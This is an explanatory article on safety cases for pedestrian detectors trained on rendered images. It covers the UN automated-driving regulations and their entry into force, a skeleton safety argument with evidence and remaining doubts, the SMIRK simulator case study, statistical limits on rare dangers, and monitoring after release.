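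Two non-binding UN documents from 2026 suggest that officials see a gap in current rules. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would regulate the data life cycle, model development and monitoring through a company's procedures instead of technical limits, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A separate UN group on AI lists data management among five stages with possible risks. Its April 2026 draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), says current rules may need evaluation to deal with the testing and updating of AI.

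Tests can take the place of rules on training data if they include the conditions that the data got wrong, because they will then expose the bad detector. But if a company trains and tests with the same renderer, and the renderer leaves out reflections on wet roads, the tests will miss the problem. A credibility assessment might catch the omission, but only if the assessors compare simulated and real wet roads. Requiring companies to disclose what their training and test images have in common would make such omissions easier to find.

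A UN document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained model as a new system version, which the manufacturer must validate and assess again before releasing it as a controlled update. After approval, a team may be able to render 10,000 training images of a newly discovered danger in a day, but validating the retrained model will take much longer.

### Entry into force

Regulation 185 is not in force as of early December 2026, although UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption. The formal notification by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect around 30 January 2027. It will not apply to countries that object or give notice that they don't intend to apply it from that date.

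The global technical regulation takes effect country by country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the regulation into national rules, or explain in writing why it can't. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until 31 July 2027. China's representative said in January that her country's regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions. Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom also support the UN rules, but their support at the forum doesn't put the rules into national law.

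### A skeleton argument

A company could build its argument for a pedestrian detector around the claim that the detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000 within its operational design domain. That domain might be town streets with speeds up to 50 km/h, by day or night, on dry or wet roads, without snow or thick fog. The detector misses a pedestrian if it has not found her by the time the car is within its stopping distance of her, or if it loses her after that.

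The domain determines the data requirements. The training set needs pedestrians of different ages and builds in every listed combination of light, weather, distance and concealment. The company also writes down its labelling rules and keeps the people, vehicles and streets used for testing out of the training set. It can then divide the main claim into smaller ones that reviewers can check.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
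|---|---|---|
| The training images cover the listed conditions | Counts from the scene files | Conditions that nobody listed |
| The labels are correct | Test scenes with known answers, samples checked by people | Mistakes in the labelling rules |
| The detector works on new rendered streets | Tests with unseen people, vehicles and streets | Flaws shared by all images from the renderer |
| **Its performance carries over to real roads** | Matched real and rendered scenes, real encounters | Rare conditions with few real examples |
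| The car recognises when it leaves the design domain | Real recordings from the limits of the domain | Gradual changes, such as thickening fog |
| The company finds new failures after release | Monitoring, incident reports, checks of recorded drives | Misses that had no visible consequence |

The fourth claim needs its own evidence because the first three can all be true of a detector that fails on every wet road. About 30,000 independent real encounters without a miss would support the overall figure, since the 3/n bound then puts the miss rate at no more than about 1 in 10,000. With that evidence, the company could question whether it needs the first three claims.

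A company needs rendered images to test its detector on dangers that are too rare to measure on real roads. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a child running out from behind a van, 30,000 encounters will include about three. Even if the detector finds all three children, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for such cases is 63%. The company can render thousands of similar scenes, but then it has to show that success in them predicts success on the road.

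There is little direct evidence that rendered results match real ones when a child steps out from behind a van at dusk, so the company has to work from similar cases. It can stage the scene with a dummy on a proving ground and compare real and rendered results for adults who step out from behind vans. It then has to argue that the agreement extends to children at dusk. The company should state that inference openly in the safety case so that a reviewer can challenge it. A mechanism parity check may give reasons to doubt the inference, but a good result can't prove it.

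The fifth claim poses a special problem for networks trained on rendered images. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend monitoring a car's inputs for signs that they differ from the training data. If that data is rendered, ordinary photographs may differ from it enough to trigger constant false alarms. Raising the threshold to stop these alarms may also suppress the warning about fog, so a team should set the threshold using real recordings from inside and outside the domain.

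### SMIRK, a safety case inside a simulator

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for a machine-learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). SMIRK is an experimental emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in an industry-grade driving simulator. When its radar detects an object ahead, a neural network trained on simulator images uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. Another check rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

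The researchers deliberately limited the design domain to a simple rural road in clear daylight. They set requirements for detection, false alarms and the accuracy of each pedestrian's position, and documented how they derived the training and test data from these requirements. They then tested the network on separate simulator images and the whole braking system in simulated encounters. They concluded that the component was safe for use in that domain, and released both the system and the safety case for others to study.

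Of the claims in the skeleton above, SMIRK has evidence for those about coverage, labels and new rendered scenes, but none for the step to real roads. Its stated setting is the simulator, so its safety argument doesn't need that evidence, but the argument would no longer hold if a manufacturer put the brake in a real car. A real camera has different noise, real clothing reflects light differently, and the check for unfamiliar images might reject real photographs. Even for a real rural road in clear daylight, the detector, the check and the braking would need new tests.

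The example is still useful because it shows how much work a careful safety argument takes, even for one simple road. It also gives other teams a full chain from requirements to tests that they can criticise and reuse, which manufacturers rarely publish.

### Imagined and unimagined dangers

Supporters of rendered data can point out that a renderer can systematically cover dangers that nobody could responsibly stage, such as a child running into traffic. Engineers can also base scenes on reports of real accidents instead of inventing them all. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Adver-City, a dataset that uses the CARLA simulator to re-create dangerous road layouts from such reports, with added glare and heavy fog.

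Covering every condition on a list is little evidence of safety in conditions the list leaves out. A team can render images of all 4,800 combinations of light, weather, distance, pedestrian and concealment without including anyone carrying a large mirror. Choosing settings at random doesn't help if no setting produces a mirror. Accident reports help only partly, because most describe crashes by human drivers, who rarely mistake a reflection for a car. A neural network may fail in situations that people handle easily and that therefore never appear in the reports.

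A team can use real driving to estimate roughly how often a car will meet a new type of encounter, which it cannot do by counting rendered scenes. Suppose the team sorts 30,000 real encounters into types and finds 15 types that occurred exactly once. By a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, the chance that the next encounter belongs to a new type is about 15 / 30,000, or 1 in 2,000. This estimate depends on how finely the team divides the types, and it holds only while the car keeps driving in similar places.

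Rendered scenes and observation of real traffic support different parts of the safety case. Rendered scenes are good evidence that a team has trained and tested for known dangers, provided the results carry over to real roads. Only observation of real traffic can show how often unknown dangers turn up. Once a test car encounters a danger the team hadn't anticipated, such as a person carrying a mirror, the team can render it in many different streets.

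This makes monitoring after release essential, but many misses don't cause a crash that would be reported, such as when a detector overlooks a pedestrian who then stops at the kerb. Near misses give an earlier warning. In a European Commission study presented to UN experts in October 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a measure can help identify risky moments, but it wasn't designed to find overlooked pedestrians, so the company also has to check random samples of recorded drives in which nothing seemed to happen.
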